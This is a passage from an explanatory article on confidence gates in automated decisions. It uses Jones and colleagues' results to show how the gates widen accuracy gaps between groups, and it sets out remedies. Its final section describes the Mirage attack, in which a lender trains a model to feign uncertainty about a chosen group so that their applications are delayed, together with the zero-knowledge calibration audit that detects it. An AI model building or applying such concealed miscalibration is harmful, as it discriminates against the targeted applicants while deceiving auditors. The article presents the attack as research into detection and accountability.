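| Claims referred to caseworkers | 22% | 50% | 25% |

The gate raises average accuracy by 9 percentage points and helps self-employed claimants slightly, but the accuracy gap between the groups grows from 20 to 27 points. Self-employed people received a quarter of the wrong decisions before the gate and receive two-thirds of those that remain. They are also more than twice as likely to wait for a caseworker.

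In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in real data. They tested gates on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. In one, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so models learned to look for tubes and other devices. The models did badly on patients who had fluid but no device, whose illness may be undiagnosed.

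Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the gate became stricter, but results for the worst group varied. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, a gate that let the model decide half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-worst group's accuracy rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the gate became stricter. On the other three datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

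Jones and colleagues examined how much of this inequality comes from the gate by comparing each gate with an imaginary one that makes the same total number of right and wrong decisions but spreads them without regard to group. In the office's example, the imaginary gate would be right on about 92% of the self-employed claims it decided, instead of 72%. The real gates did substantially worse than the imaginary ones for the worst-served group.

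Jones and colleagues explain the effect with a quantity called the margin. It equals the model's confidence if a prediction is right, and minus its confidence if the prediction is wrong. A gate with threshold τ keeps the predictions with margins of at least τ or at most −τ, so

accuracy = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

If a group's margins follow a bell curve, a stricter gate raises the model's accuracy on that group when the model was right more than half the time before gating, and lowers it otherwise. The next table applies the formula to three groups whose margins have a standard deviation of 1.

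| Average margin | Accuracy without a gate | Accuracy at τ = 1 | Cases decided at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

The first group starts with the highest accuracy and gains the most. The third loses accuracy because its most confident predictions are mostly wrong. Real margins don't always follow a bell curve, which helps explain the mixed results on some datasets.

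### Remedies for unequal gates

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to make the model more equal before adding a gate. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all cases, so a small group has little influence. A method called group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimize max_g E[loss | group g]

With models trained this way, stricter gates improved the worst group's accuracy at about the same rate as the imaginary gates. Small gaps remained on two datasets, including the chest X-rays. As with group-wise calibration, the main drawback is that an organization must know which group each case belongs to, and the benefits office may not have data on ethnicity or disability.

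The office could instead set a stricter threshold for self-employed claimants, but this works poorly if the most confident predictions about them are no more accurate than the rest. The office could then send all their claims to caseworkers. If caseworkers make no mistakes, this would add 50 reviews and prevent 14 mistakes, which is worthwhile at 1 unit a review and at least 5 units a mistake. But every self-employed claimant would wait for a decision, while most employees would get one immediately.

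The NHS study found no systematic differences between demographic groups in the performance of Google's mammography system, which shows that a gap between groups isn't inevitable. That result concerns the model's accuracy, so a programme that gave low-risk scans fewer readings would still need to check missed cancers, recalls and waiting times in each group.

### Using uncertainty to refuse service

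Rabanser's warning that organizations can fake uncertainty to deny people service applies to lenders too. A lender that rejects applicants from a particular group risks an investigation for discrimination. If it labels them "uncertain" instead, it can demand more documents until they give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a model that fakes uncertainty about a chosen group, and proposes a way to detect the deception.

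Their attack, Mirage, trains a model normally on everyone except the chosen people. For them, it rewards the model for giving the right answer with low confidence. With C possible answers, the target confidence in the right one is

ε + (1 − ε)/C

where ε is a small number that the lender picks. With two answers and ε = 0.20, the target is 0.60. The model still prefers the right answer, but a gate set at 0.95 would refer nearly everyone in the chosen group.

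In one experiment, a model predicted whether people would repay a loan. The researchers used Mirage to lower the model's confidence in its predictions for applicants under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted to borrow for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy stayed at about 94% for this group and 92% overall, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

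A calibration audit can reveal the attack, especially if it examines each range of scores separately. In the loan experiment, expected calibration error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, but the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.114 in the range that Mirage targeted.

The lender could cheat by giving the auditor scores from a different model, or refuse an audit to protect its trade secrets. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The audit has four steps:

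1. The lender commits to one model, so that it can't swap in another later.
2. It proves that this model produced the scores for a set of test cases with known answers.
3. It proves that it sorted the cases into the correct ranges of scores.
4. It proves whether the gap between confidence and accuracy stays within the auditor's limit in every range.

The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing else about how it works. The proof takes 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, so 10,000 cases would take about 70 minutes. For a much larger model that estimates age from photographs of faces, each case takes 333 seconds, and 10,000 would take about 39 days on the researchers' laptop. An auditor could save time by using more computers or fewer cases, though a smaller sample is more likely to miss a small group.

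The test cases have to include enough of the people the lender targeted. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those people from the test set, Mirage became much harder to detect. A larger ε also makes the attack harder to detect, but it makes the targeted people harder to separate from everyone else. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination.

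The proof covers only the scores. A lender could pass the audit with an honest model and then delay reviewing applicants it didn't want. A regulator would also need to compare how often the lender refers applicants from each group for review, how long they wait and how many give up before getting a decision.
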